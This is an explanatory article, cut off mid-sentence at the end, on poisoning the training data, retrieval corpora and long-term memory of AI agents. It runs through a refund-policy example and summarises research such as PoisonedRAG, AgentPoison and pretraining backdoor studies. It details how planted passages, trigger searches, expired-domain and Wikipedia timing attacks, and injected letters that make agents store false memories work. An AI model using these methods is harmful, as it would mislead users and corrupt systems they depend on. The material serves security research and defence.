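# Knowledge base poisoning in retrieval-augmented and agentic AI systems

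## Where an agent keeps its knowledge and how it can be corrupted

Knowledge base poisoning means placing false or malicious content in the material an AI system relies on as known, so that the system behaves differently later. These systems run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Many are agents, in which the model works through a task in steps and calls tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment system. This makes a false fact more harmful, because an agent may act on it, for example by sending money, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

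An agent draws its knowledge from three stores. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The corpus is a collection of documents that software fetches passages from while the agent works. Long-term memory holds entries that the agent saves in one session and can use in later ones. In a hypothetical case, an online shop gives refunds for 30 days, and an attacker wants the support agent that answers questions about returns to tell customers they have 90 days.

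### Who can write to each store

What a model can say without looking anything up comes from its weights. Only the developer sets the weights, but many people supply the text used to train them. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes how developers scrape training data from across the internet. A published dataset may be just a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy one of the domains and change what it serves. People who write example answers or rate the model's output can also poison the model, and anyone can offer a ready-made model that is already poisoned.

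Poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it, which can take months. Systems that learn continually are the exception. Microsoft's Tay chatbot updated itself from Twitter conversations in 2016, and Microsoft took it down after less than a day. The damage is hard to undo because a fact has no single place in the weights from which an engineer could delete it. The thorough remedy is to retrain from scratch or from a checkpoint that predates the poison. Methods that adjust the weights to cancel the influence of particular records need less computation but offer weaker guarantees. NIST discusses both approaches as ways to remove private data, but the choice is the same for poison. NIST also cites research in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a chosen trigger, survived both further training by later users and extra safety training.

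The corpus is much easier to change than the trained model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which gave retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) its name, paired a trained model with an outside store of passages so that people could inspect, revise and replace the system's knowledge. Staff who edit the shop's help pages can write to its corpus, and so can nearly anyone else if it also takes in web pages or customer reviews. A change takes effect once the new text is indexed. Deleting the document and its index entry reverses the change, provided somebody knows which document to delete. Easy revision is an advantage of the design, but it is also why an attacker might prefer planting a page to waiting for a training run.

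Long-term memory differs from both because the agent, or a helper program that watches it, writes the entries. Anyone whose text the agent reads therefore has some chance of shaping an entry, which can take effect as early as the next session. An entry can be hard to remove fully because, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, one item can leave derivatives in dialogue logs, summaries, search indexes, general "lessons" and stores that several agents share. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents clean up by poisoning their memories, then giving them a neutral prompt that did not identify the poison. In 56.1 per cent of the poisoned cases, the agents removed or neutralised the poison and kept every required harmless memory intact.

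### One question, step by step

Before customers ask any questions, the RAG software splits the shop's documents into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A customer then writes, "How long do I have to send this back?"

1. The software embeds the question with the same kind of model.
2. It scores every passage $p$ against the question $q$, commonly by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings: $\text{sim}(q,p) = \frac{e(q)\cdot e(p)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(p)\rVert}$. A score near 1 means that the two point in almost the same direction.
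3. It keeps the top $k$ passages. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the winners are the returns policy at 0.81, the gift-card terms at 0.64 and the delivery page at 0.58 (invented numbers).
4. It puts those passages into the prompt with the question, and the language model writes the answer: 30 days.

Step 2 does not check whether a passage is true. If an attacker plants a passage that gives a 90-day refund period and it scores 0.86, it ranks first and pushes the delivery page out of the results. The model then has both the 90-day and 30-day figures in its context, and the attack succeeds if it repeats the 90-day one.

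Real systems add stages around this core, such as a second ranking pass, and an attacker can interfere at several of them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the literature by where each attack first acts. Of 64 attack papers, 42 describe attacks that plant content before retrieval starts. Only 4 of the 56 papers on defences describe ones that work primarily at that point.

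### One turn of the memory cycle

A memory-equipped agent retrieves, acts and writes. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put this in two lines. Let $M$ be the stored memories, $U$ the user's input together with any attached document, and $R$, $G$ and $W$ the functions that retrieve, generate and write. Then

$$y = G(U, R(U, M)), \qquad M' = M \cup W(U, M).$$

The agent answers using the input and the memories it retrieved. The memory writer adds the entries it selects to the memory bank, and the next session starts from the updated bank, $M'$.

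Agents differ in how they save and retrieve memories. Some assistants give the model a memory tool to call when something seems worth keeping, while others use a separate manager model that sees the conversation afterwards. To retrieve memories, a system may rank them by embedding similarity, as in RAG, or ask a second model to choose. It may also load every memory into every session, in which case an attacker doesn't need to get a poisoned memory selected.

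Unlike a plain RAG system, an agent can store what it reads and use it as knowledge in later tasks, without anyone reviewing it first.

### The same false fact in each store

To get "90 days" into the weights, the attacker has to plant the claim in text before the model is trained on it. They can post reviews and forum answers that mention the shop's 90-day refunds and hope that a developer collects them for training. They can also work the claim into support chats that the shop later uses to fine-tune its model (train it further on the shop's own examples). If the model learns the association, the agent will answer "90 days" even with no document in its context, and someone who audits the shop's files will find nothing wrong.

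An attacker can corrupt the corpus with a single page, either by editing a neglected help article or by publishing a page on a site that the shop's software indexes. If its wording closely matches customers' questions, the page will rank high in the agent's searches, and the agent may even cite it.

To poison the agent's memory, the attacker sends a complaint with an attached letter written to make the agent save a note that the refund period is now 90 days. Once the note is saved, the attack no longer needs the letter. If the shop keeps one memory for all customers, the agent can retrieve the note a week later in a chat with someone else. If each customer has a separate memory, the damage is probably limited to the attacker's own account, which may be all the attacker wanted.

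### Admitted, retrieved, used

Each of these attacks must meet three conditions to succeed. The content must get into the store. The system must then learn it, if the store is the model's weights, or retrieve it, if the store is a corpus or memory. Finally, the model must use it in what it says or does. A 90-day note fails if the agent never saves it, never recalls it, or recalls it but disregards it.

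Research on document corpora usually takes for granted that the attacker can add text, and names only two conditions for success, that the text is retrieved and that it steers the answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes the common assumption that the attacker can write to part of the corpus but has no control over users' questions and can see little or nothing of the system's internals. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) presents an attack designed to meet both conditions. With five planted texts per target question among 2,681,468 clean ones, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the target questions drawn from NQ, a question-answering dataset. This result does not measure how hard it would be to get the five texts into a well-guarded database.

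Write $A$ for admitted, $R$ for retrieved (or learned) and $U$ for used. The end-to-end rate is

$$P(A, R, U) = P(A)\times P(R \mid A)\times P(U \mid A, R).$$

By the chain rule of probability, the end-to-end success rate is the product of the stage rates. The stages need not be independent, but each rate must be measured only on the cases that passed the previous stage. Suppose the attacker sends the shop 100 poisoned letters. The agent saves the false note from 60 of them. In 45 of those 60 cases, a later question about refunds retrieves the note, and in 36 of those 45 the agent tells the customer 90 days. The stage rates are 60, 75 and 80 per cent, so the end-to-end rate is 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 36 per cent. Reporting only the 80 per cent would make the attack look more than twice as successful as it was.

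A published success rate can be mistaken for an attack's overall success rate when it counts only cases where the poison was already in the model's context. In agent tasks related to the poison, Pulipaka and colleagues found that models acted on a poisoned memory in 60 to 89 per cent of trials once it was in context. The end-to-end range was 3.0 to 66.0 per cent when a separate model chose which memories to load. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a memory tool, stored only 6.5 per cent of the poisons aimed at agent actions, but it acted on 60 per cent of those the experimenters placed in its context for a related task. The survey by Lin and colleagues lists a similar gap for the InjecMEM attack, which succeeded in 76.6 per cent of cases given retrieval but 35.6 per cent overall, implying that the poison was retrieved less than half the time.

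Chen and colleagues tracked the same malicious content from storage in memory to harmful result, in 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The content persisted in memory in 84.2 per cent of cases. In 59.6 per cent of those, the agent went on to recall it, adopt it and produce a harmful result, which amounts to 50.3 per cent of all cases. The experimenters delivered the content to the agent themselves, so this rate applies only once malicious content has reached the agent. A model did most of the judging and agreed with each of two human annotators on roughly 91 per cent of 500 sampled records, so small differences between systems deserve some caution.

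Papers also name and calculate these rates differently, so the same percentage can represent quite different risks. Here, *write success* is the share of trials in which the poison ends up in memory, *retrieval success* is the share in which a later session fetches it, and *use success* is the share in which it changes behaviour. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), which introduces a benchmark named MPBench, uses "attack success rate" for write success and "retrieval success rate" for influence on the agent's later behaviour, which is use success. It measures this influence as a share of all successful writes, whereas *Hidden in Memory* measures it as a share of only the memories already in context.

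### Prompt injection, and corruption without an attacker

Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that an agent reads while doing a task for someone else. It works because, as NIST explains, language model applications do not give data and instructions separate channels. The overlap with poisoning is large but not complete. A letter that tricks the support agent into approving a refund on the spot is only an injection, and its influence on the agent ends with the session. A letter that tricks the agent into saving the 90-day note uses injection to poison the agent's stored knowledge. A help page that states the wrong period in plain prose is poisoning without injection, because it contains no instructions.

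Lin and colleagues note that a defence that checks a single turn cannot detect both the start and the end of a delayed attack. The agent reads the letter before anyone has received a wrong refund, and the letter is gone by the time someone does.

Usage of the word "poisoning" also varies. NIST ties data poisoning to control over training data and classifies attacks through documents that a system reads at runtime as indirect prompt injection. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang et al., 2025), a testing manual from an industry association, uses "knowledge base poisoning" more broadly, to cover training data, external sources and internal storage. According to the guide, the risk can also arise internally, through "recursive self-retraining, feedback loops, or memory saturation", and gradually degrade or corrupt what the agent knows.

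The shop's agent could arrive at "90 days" by any of these routes without an attacker. The shop might retrain the agent on its own past chats, including a batch that contains the error (repeated at scale, training on model output can lead to model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety). Customers might rate the agent higher when it promises longer refund periods, and the shop might train on those ratings. Or the agent's memory might fill up with old notes, including a 90-day Christmas exception that has lost its date. The guide asserts these risks without measuring them, but its distinction between deliberate and gradual corruption is useful in practice. An investigator can hope to find and remove the source of a deliberate poison, whereas gradual corruption may have no single bad entry, and each step may have looked reasonable to whoever approved it.

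### What attackers want and what they can reach

The refund attacker wants a wrong answer, but if the agent can issue payments, the same false fact produces a harmful action, a refund on day 70. A different attacker, perhaps a competitor, may only want to make the agent useless. *Needle-in-RAG* cites work in which a single "blocker" document reliably made a system refuse to answer the questions the document targeted. NIST classifies wrong answers and actions as integrity violations and loss of service as an availability breakdown. It also lists two other aims that poisoning can serve, stealing private information and unlocking uses that the developer has forbidden.

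Attacks also differ in breadth. *PoisonedRAG* fixes its target questions in advance. In a broader attack, the attacker tries to change every future answer about a topic, however customers phrase the question. Xu and colleagues classify 31 of the 64 attack papers as having broad targets, a category that includes attempts to extract unknown records, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers as protecting against such attacks.

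NIST distinguishes four capabilities an attacker may have. An attacker who controls the training data can alter the model's weights indirectly, and one who controls the model can alter them directly. Control of resources, meaning documents or web pages that the system will read, allows an attacker to alter the corpus and often the agent's memory. Query access is the ability to send the system messages, as any customer can. If the agent remembers its conversations, an attacker can use those messages to add to its memory.

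The attacker's knowledge of the system is a separate scale, from white-box (the attacker sees everything, including the weights) to black-box (almost nothing). Keeping these details secret offers limited protection. The attacker in *Hidden in Memory* cannot see the victim's weights or stored memories and controls only a document that the user opens. Finding wording that worked required an automated search, with many trials on assistants whose memory writes the experimenters could observe. In 99.8 per cent of trials with this wording, GPT-5.5 used its own memory tool to store a false memory meant to change its conversational behaviour.

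## Corrupting the training data

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, using much smaller sets of example conversations and ratings of its answers. Poison can enter through any of this material, including the ratings and any text that other models wrote.

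### How text becomes weights

At each point in a training document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token that actually comes next, the loss is $-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is large when the model gave that token a low probability. The training software then nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the loss:

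$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\left[-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the step. If the document is a forum post claiming that the shop gives refunds for 90 days, the step makes the model slightly more likely to write "90" in sentences about the shop's refunds. The step is the same whether or not the post is true. After enough of these steps, the model may repeat the claim even when a customer's question looks nothing like the post.

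A backdoor relies on the same process. The planted documents contain the trigger followed by the behaviour the attacker wants, so training mostly changes what the model writes after the trigger.

Staff can't search the weights for "90 days" as they could search the shop's corpus. They have to question the model and hope to find the right topic or, for a backdoor, the right trigger. General tests of ability give little warning of either backdoors or planted false facts. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran eight standard benchmarks on a model they had backdoored, and every score was within one percentage point of the clean model's. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one model on false capital cities and another on the true ones. On a general knowledge test of 14,042 questions,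 the model trained on false capitals scored only 0.31 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance.

A developer who has kept the training data can search that instead, but a false sentence in plain prose looks much like the billions of other sentences in the data.

### How outsiders get text into training data

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so.

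The first, split-view poisoning, relies on buying expired domains. A dataset's compiler lists the web addresses of images, and people who download the images after a domain has changed hands may get different ones from those the compiler saw. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets. They bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the visitors, returning only error messages. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, and made a model trained on it misclassify a chosen image in 60 per cent of attempts.

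The other method, frontrunning, poisons text by editing Wikipedia articles shortly before they are copied. Developers who want the articles use Wikipedia's published snapshots, and at the time its software copied the English articles in a fixed order on the 1st and 20th of each month. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would copy a given article to within about 30 minutes. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but roughly a third of reversions took more than an hour, and a malicious edit that is live when the article is copied stays in the snapshot permanently. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles this way, with a median of 8.2 per cent for the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and the estimate ignores the limits and bans that would probably stop someone from editing on that scale.

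In response, the maintainers of six of the datasets now provide a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The researchers added an option to the most popular download tool to check these hashes. The check also rejects many images that were changed harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because sites resize and recompress pictures. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators revert bad edits. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. They also checked two of the datasets for split-view poisoning and found no signs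 of it.

Comment sections offer a newer route, which needs neither an expired domain nor good timing. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on an ordinary web page would end up in training data. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several open training datasets, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with poison and ran the extraction and filtering software that built one such dataset, Dolma 3. The poison survived extraction 71.9 per cent of the time, and 5.5 per cent of what remained passed the filters:

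$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. That count includes pages with no comments. An attacker who skipped those would need to try only about 6,300, assuming every site accepted the comment and the crawler visited every page. Both figures are based on a simulation of one open pipeline, and the large AI companies may filter differently.

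The form of the poison also affects whether it survives preprocessing. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural strings but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

### Why the number of documents matters more than their share

Souly and colleagues tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of a model's pretraining data. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. Each model had about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained the two smaller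 sizes on half and double that amount, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, intended to make the model useless whenever the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers had each finished model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and random tokens score very high. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the researchers counted the attack as successful.

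The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this made almost no difference to the attack.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. Their share of the data was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{20 \times 600{,}000{,}000} = 0.0035\%$$

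for the smallest model, and

$$\frac{420{,}000}{20 \times 13{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.00016\%$$

for the largest. If the attack had needed a constant 0.0035 per cent, the attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents to reach the largest model. Since 250 were enough, the attacker's work stays the same as models grow, while the amount of web text in which to hide the documents increases.

Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different backdoor, a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway checkpoint and mixed in poison at rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model saw, regardless of the rate. The attack needed more samples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of texts the model processes before each update.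 The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text to learn the backdoor, though they didn't test this directly.

The same held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. The team fitted a curve to these results that gives the success rate as $0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. On that curve, a dataset 100 times larger requires only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate, although the team warns that other formulas would fit too.

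They repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced success rates above 80 per cent, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. However, the number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant only when the training settings stay the same. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

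Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In the Pythia experiments, the attack success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 additional steps, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. At first the model also reacted to some phrases that resembled the trigger, but clean training soon stopped this. An attacker may therefore benefit from poisoning early, because later clean training makes the backdoor more precise and so harder to notice. The backdoors weakened more in fine-tuning, where clean examples eventually brought the success rate close to zero when all the poisoned examples came first.

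These experiments show how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a model once the documents are in the training data. They don't show that anyone could get 250 documents past a developer's filters, or that the backdoor would still work in a finished product. The researchers acknowledge that they have not demonstrated an attack that persists through realistic post-training. They tested only simple behaviours and pretrained no model larger than 13 billion parameters. At the two model sizes where they varied the amount of training data, they used at most 40 tokens per parameter.

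### Planting a false belief

A model easily learns to produce gibberish after a trigger because the trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, so only the poisoned documents show what should follow it. Teaching a model that a vaccine is dangerous is harder, because many clean documents contradict the claim and the model has to repeat it in answers to questions the attacker never wrote. The number of poisoned documents needed may therefore grow with the amount of true text instead of staying constant. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more data.

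The best-known evidence on planted facts comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The study simulated an attack on The Pile, a public training dataset, by replacing some of its text with medical misinformation, without using a trigger. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the study, corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the data led to a significantly greater risk of medical harm. Clinicians judged the harm in the models' output without knowing which model had produced it. The study did not test whether an attacker could get the misinformation into the dataset. Most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed's collections of papers and abstracts, which are much harder for an outsider to add text to than a comment section.

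An attacker who can edit a model's weights does not need to corrupt its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes planting false biomedical facts by altering 1.1 per cent of a model's weights. This is a risk for people who download models from unfamiliar sources.

Graf and colleagues measured a milder kind of belief, a preference for one brand over another. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short passages in favour of, for example, Citroën over Renault, then tested which brand each model rated higher in 20 unseen comparisons. When the poison made up 0.001 per cent of the tokens, the largest model rated the attacker's choice higher 63.7 per cent of the time, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. This modest shift took about 520,000 tokens of poison, slightly more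 than Souly and colleagues used to make a model ten times larger produce gibberish in response to a trigger.

The smallest model, poisoned at the same rate, moved by only 3 points. That rate gave it just 26,000 tokens of poison, so the difference may be another sign that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data.

Heavier exposure can replace a fact the model had learned. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training existing models on plausible false claims. At poisoning ratios of 50 to 100 per cent, more than 55 per cent of answers flipped from right to wrong. The flips came suddenly and spread to prompts outside the poisoned set. An outsider could not come close to these ratios in pretraining, but a company that regularly updates a model on a narrow stream of news or forum posts could conceivably reach them.

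### When the model acts on a planted fact

In most of these studies, researchers measured success by asking the model about the planted claim. Tian and Rizoiu tested what happens when the model has to use the claim. They trained eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 statements per country of the form "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models assigned a higher probability to the false capital than to the true one in 95.8 to 100 per cent of tests.

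The models were then tested in a guessing game. A simple program listed eight cities, asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four of them, and picked the city that best fitted the answers. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. Overall accuracy fell further, by as much as 26.4 points, because a mixture of answers, some pointing to Paris and some to Berlin, can lead the program to a third city. In an agent, a planted fact may therefore cause errors that look unrelated to it. Asking about a poisoned fact directly can also fail to reveal it, since some models that still preferred the true capital made more false choices in the game.

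The researchers saw something similar with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. That many people had faced legal action of some kind (183), but police had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages from the posts and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Fifteen of its 36 answers stated that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 included the number 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

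To find out which part of the posts had this effect, the researchers rewrote the passages. When the passages included the phrase "arrests for arson", 58.3 per cent of answers gave the false story, even though the passages also gave the correct number, 24. This part of the study covers one rumour and one model.

### What survives post-training

Most people use a model only after post-training, and findings differ on how much of the poisoning survives it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1 per cent poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on good example answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse ones. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect; the exception was a backdoor meant to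 unlock harmful answers. A trigger that made the model produce gibberish worked on up to 100 per cent of prompts, and this attack persisted even when only 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned. The other two surviving attacks were a trigger that made the model reveal its confidential instructions and an attack that planted false claims about products and facts, which needed no trigger.

In Graf and colleagues' experiments, the effect mostly faded. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, supervised fine-tuning left the smallest model with about 40 per cent of its planted brand preference, but models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 per cent. When the planted passages had no labels marking them as a question and answer, the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost the preference entirely. These results don't directly contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who count any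 measurable effect as persistence. Still, the trend with size is encouraging for defending against plain false claims, if it continues beyond the small models tested.

As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues took the models poisoned with their language-switching backdoor and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero for Pythia, and 100 fine-tuning examples brought it below 30 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. In earlier "sleeper agent" experiments, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they planted the backdoors after pretraining.

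Post-training may be best at removing behaviour it directly trains against, which would explain many of these results. Safety training includes many harmful requests, so it works against a backdoor that makes the model comply with them, but developers have no reason to include examples that discourage random tokens after an unknown phrase. This doesn't explain why the planted preference about French cars shrank in Graf and colleagues' experiment, since their fine-tuning data wasn't specifically meant to correct such opinions.

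Training a poisoned model on true statements is a more direct remedy, but it requires knowing which fact is false. Tian and Rizoiu compared it with continued training on unrelated text, which didn't help. After 2,048 further updates without the affected countries, one set of models gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Models trained on true statements answered direct questions correctly 96.4 to 100 per cent of the time, but chose correctly in the guessing game only 10.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that had never been poisoned scored 88.4 per cent in the game after the same extra training.

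That collapse occurred when false statements replaced the true ones in the training data. When Tian and Rizoiu added the false statements alongside the true ones, the corrected models scored 82.7 per cent. Someone who plants comments across the web can only add to the true text, so the milder result is probably closer to the damage an outsider could do.

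## Planting documents in a retrieval corpus

A false statement in a retrieval corpus competes only with the few passages that the retriever fetches for a particular question, whereas one in training data competes with all the other training data on the subject. An attacker who can guess a question can write a passage for it in advance.

### Two conditions for a poisoned passage

Zou, Geng and colleagues describe the basic attack design in *PoisonedRAG*. The attacker picks a target question $q$ and a wrong answer $r$, then writes a passage $p$ that must be retrieved for $q$ and lead the model to answer $r$.

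If $s_{(k)}(q)$ is the similarity score of the $k$-th best clean passage for the question, a single planted passage enters the top $k$ when

$$\text{sim}(q,p) > s_{(k)}(q).$$

To make sure that the passage steers the answer, Zou and colleagues require the model to give the wrong answer when the passage is the only context it has:

$$\text{LLM}(q,\{p\}) = r.$$

In practice, the prompt will usually contain clean passages too. The researchers reason that a planted passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside them.

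The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would score very high in retrieval but contain no answer, while a convincing false statement might use different words from the question and never reach the model. Zou and colleagues therefore build the passage from two parts, $p = s \oplus i$, where $\oplus$ means joining the texts. The first part, $s$, gets the passage retrieved, and the second, $i$, steers the model's answer.

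To produce $i$, the attacker has a language model write about 30 words supporting the wrong answer, then checks that a model shown only those words gives that answer. If not, the attacker tries again. With GPT-4 as the writer, this took between one and three queries on average.

How the attacker produces $s$ depends on what they know about the retriever. In the black-box version, they can neither inspect nor query it, so they use the question itself as $s$ because it is the closest possible match. For the online shop, the planted text would look like an FAQ entry, with the question "How long do I have to send this back?" followed by a sentence about the 90-day refund period.

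In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's weights, which is realistic when a company uses a published retriever. They search for the opening that brings the whole passage as close as possible to the question:

$$s = \arg\max_{s'}\ \text{sim}(q,\, s' \oplus i).$$

The search starts from the question and swaps words for others that raise the score. It takes about 26 seconds per passage and can turn the opening into gibberish. A slower method that substitutes only synonyms keeps the text readable.

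### A top-5 ranking

Suppose the shop's software fetches five passages per question, and the attacker has planted three that give a 90-day refund period. The scores below are invented.

| Rank | Passage | Score | Reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted passage A | 0.86 | Yes |
| 2 | Returns policy (30 days) | 0.81 | Yes |
| 3 | Planted passage B | 0.79 | Yes |
| 4 | Gift-card terms | 0.64 | Yes |
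| 5 | Delivery page | 0.58 | Yes |
| 6 | Planted passage C | 0.57 | No |
| 7 | Exchanges page | 0.55 | No |
| 8 | Opening hours | 0.49 | No |

The fifth-best clean passage scores 0.49, so any of the three planted passages would have reached the model if planted alone. Together, they also compete with one another for the five places, and A and B take two while C narrowly misses the last one. The model receives "90 days" twice and "30 days" once.

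To keep the real policy out of the prompt, the attacker would need five passages scoring above 0.81. In general, five planted passages fill the top five only if each one scores higher than every clean passage.

### What PoisonedRAG achieved

In the main experiments, Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each target question, and the retriever fetched five. On average, 89 to 100 per cent of the retrieved passages were planted ones.

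The researchers tested the attack on 100 target questions from each of three question-answering datasets. All the questions had short factual answers, and GPT-4 generated the wrong answers that the attack tried to elicit. The eight models tested ranged from 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna to GPT-4 and PaLM 2. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the model's output.

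| Dataset | Clean passages | Success, black-box | Success, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 93–99% | 91–99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 89–96% | 74–93% |

The ranges cover the eight models. Access to the retriever helped less than one might expect, because copying the question into the passage already filled most of the places in the retrieved results. The researchers suspect that swapping words sometimes damaged the passage's meaning, and that including the question also helps persuade the model.

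Counting any appearance of the wrong answer as a success somewhat overstates the attack's success rate. When the researchers checked GPT-4's answers to the NQ questions by hand, the black-box attack's success rate fell from 97 to 92 per cent. In one answer, GPT-4 repeated a planted claim about who composed a musical but explained that it was true only in an alternate universe, a detail from the planted passage.

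On NQ, with PaLM 2 as the model, planting only the question filled all of the top five results but produced the wrong answer 3 per cent of the time. Planting only the false statement filled about half of them and produced the wrong answer 69 per cent of the time. On HotpotQA, the false statement alone produced the wrong answer every time, so an attacker may not need to include the question when the false statement already resembles it.

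The attack also depended heavily on poisoned passages displacing clean ones. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved passages were poisoned. On NQ, the black-box attack succeeded in 48 per cent of cases with one poisoned passage, 76 with two, 84 with three, 90 with four and 100 with five. The headline figure of 97 per cent therefore mostly describes cases in which the model received no clean passages.

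Of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, 0.3 per cent retrieved a passage planted in the black-box attack, and none of the answers changed. This makes the attack hard to notice, but it also means that the attacker has to write new passages for each targeted question.

### Triggers that work on any request

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a trigger so that the attacker does not have to target each question. The targeted agents look up earlier cases or passages before acting. A typical entry pairs a past request with the solution that worked, and the agent gives the model the most similar entries as examples to follow. The attacker adds a few entries that pair a harmful action with an ordinary request containing the trigger.

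The attack depends on the choice of trigger. Clean entries form clusters in the embedding space and leave other regions empty. The attacker looks for a trigger that moves any request containing it into an empty region. The planted entries contain the same trigger, so they lie in that region too and are the nearest neighbours of any triggered request. A request without the trigger stays among the clean entries, and the agent handles it normally.

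To find such a trigger $t$, the search takes a sample $Q$ of ordinary requests and the centres $c_1,\dots,c_m$ of the clean clusters. With $e$ for the embedding and $\bar e_t$ for the average embedding of the triggered requests, it minimises

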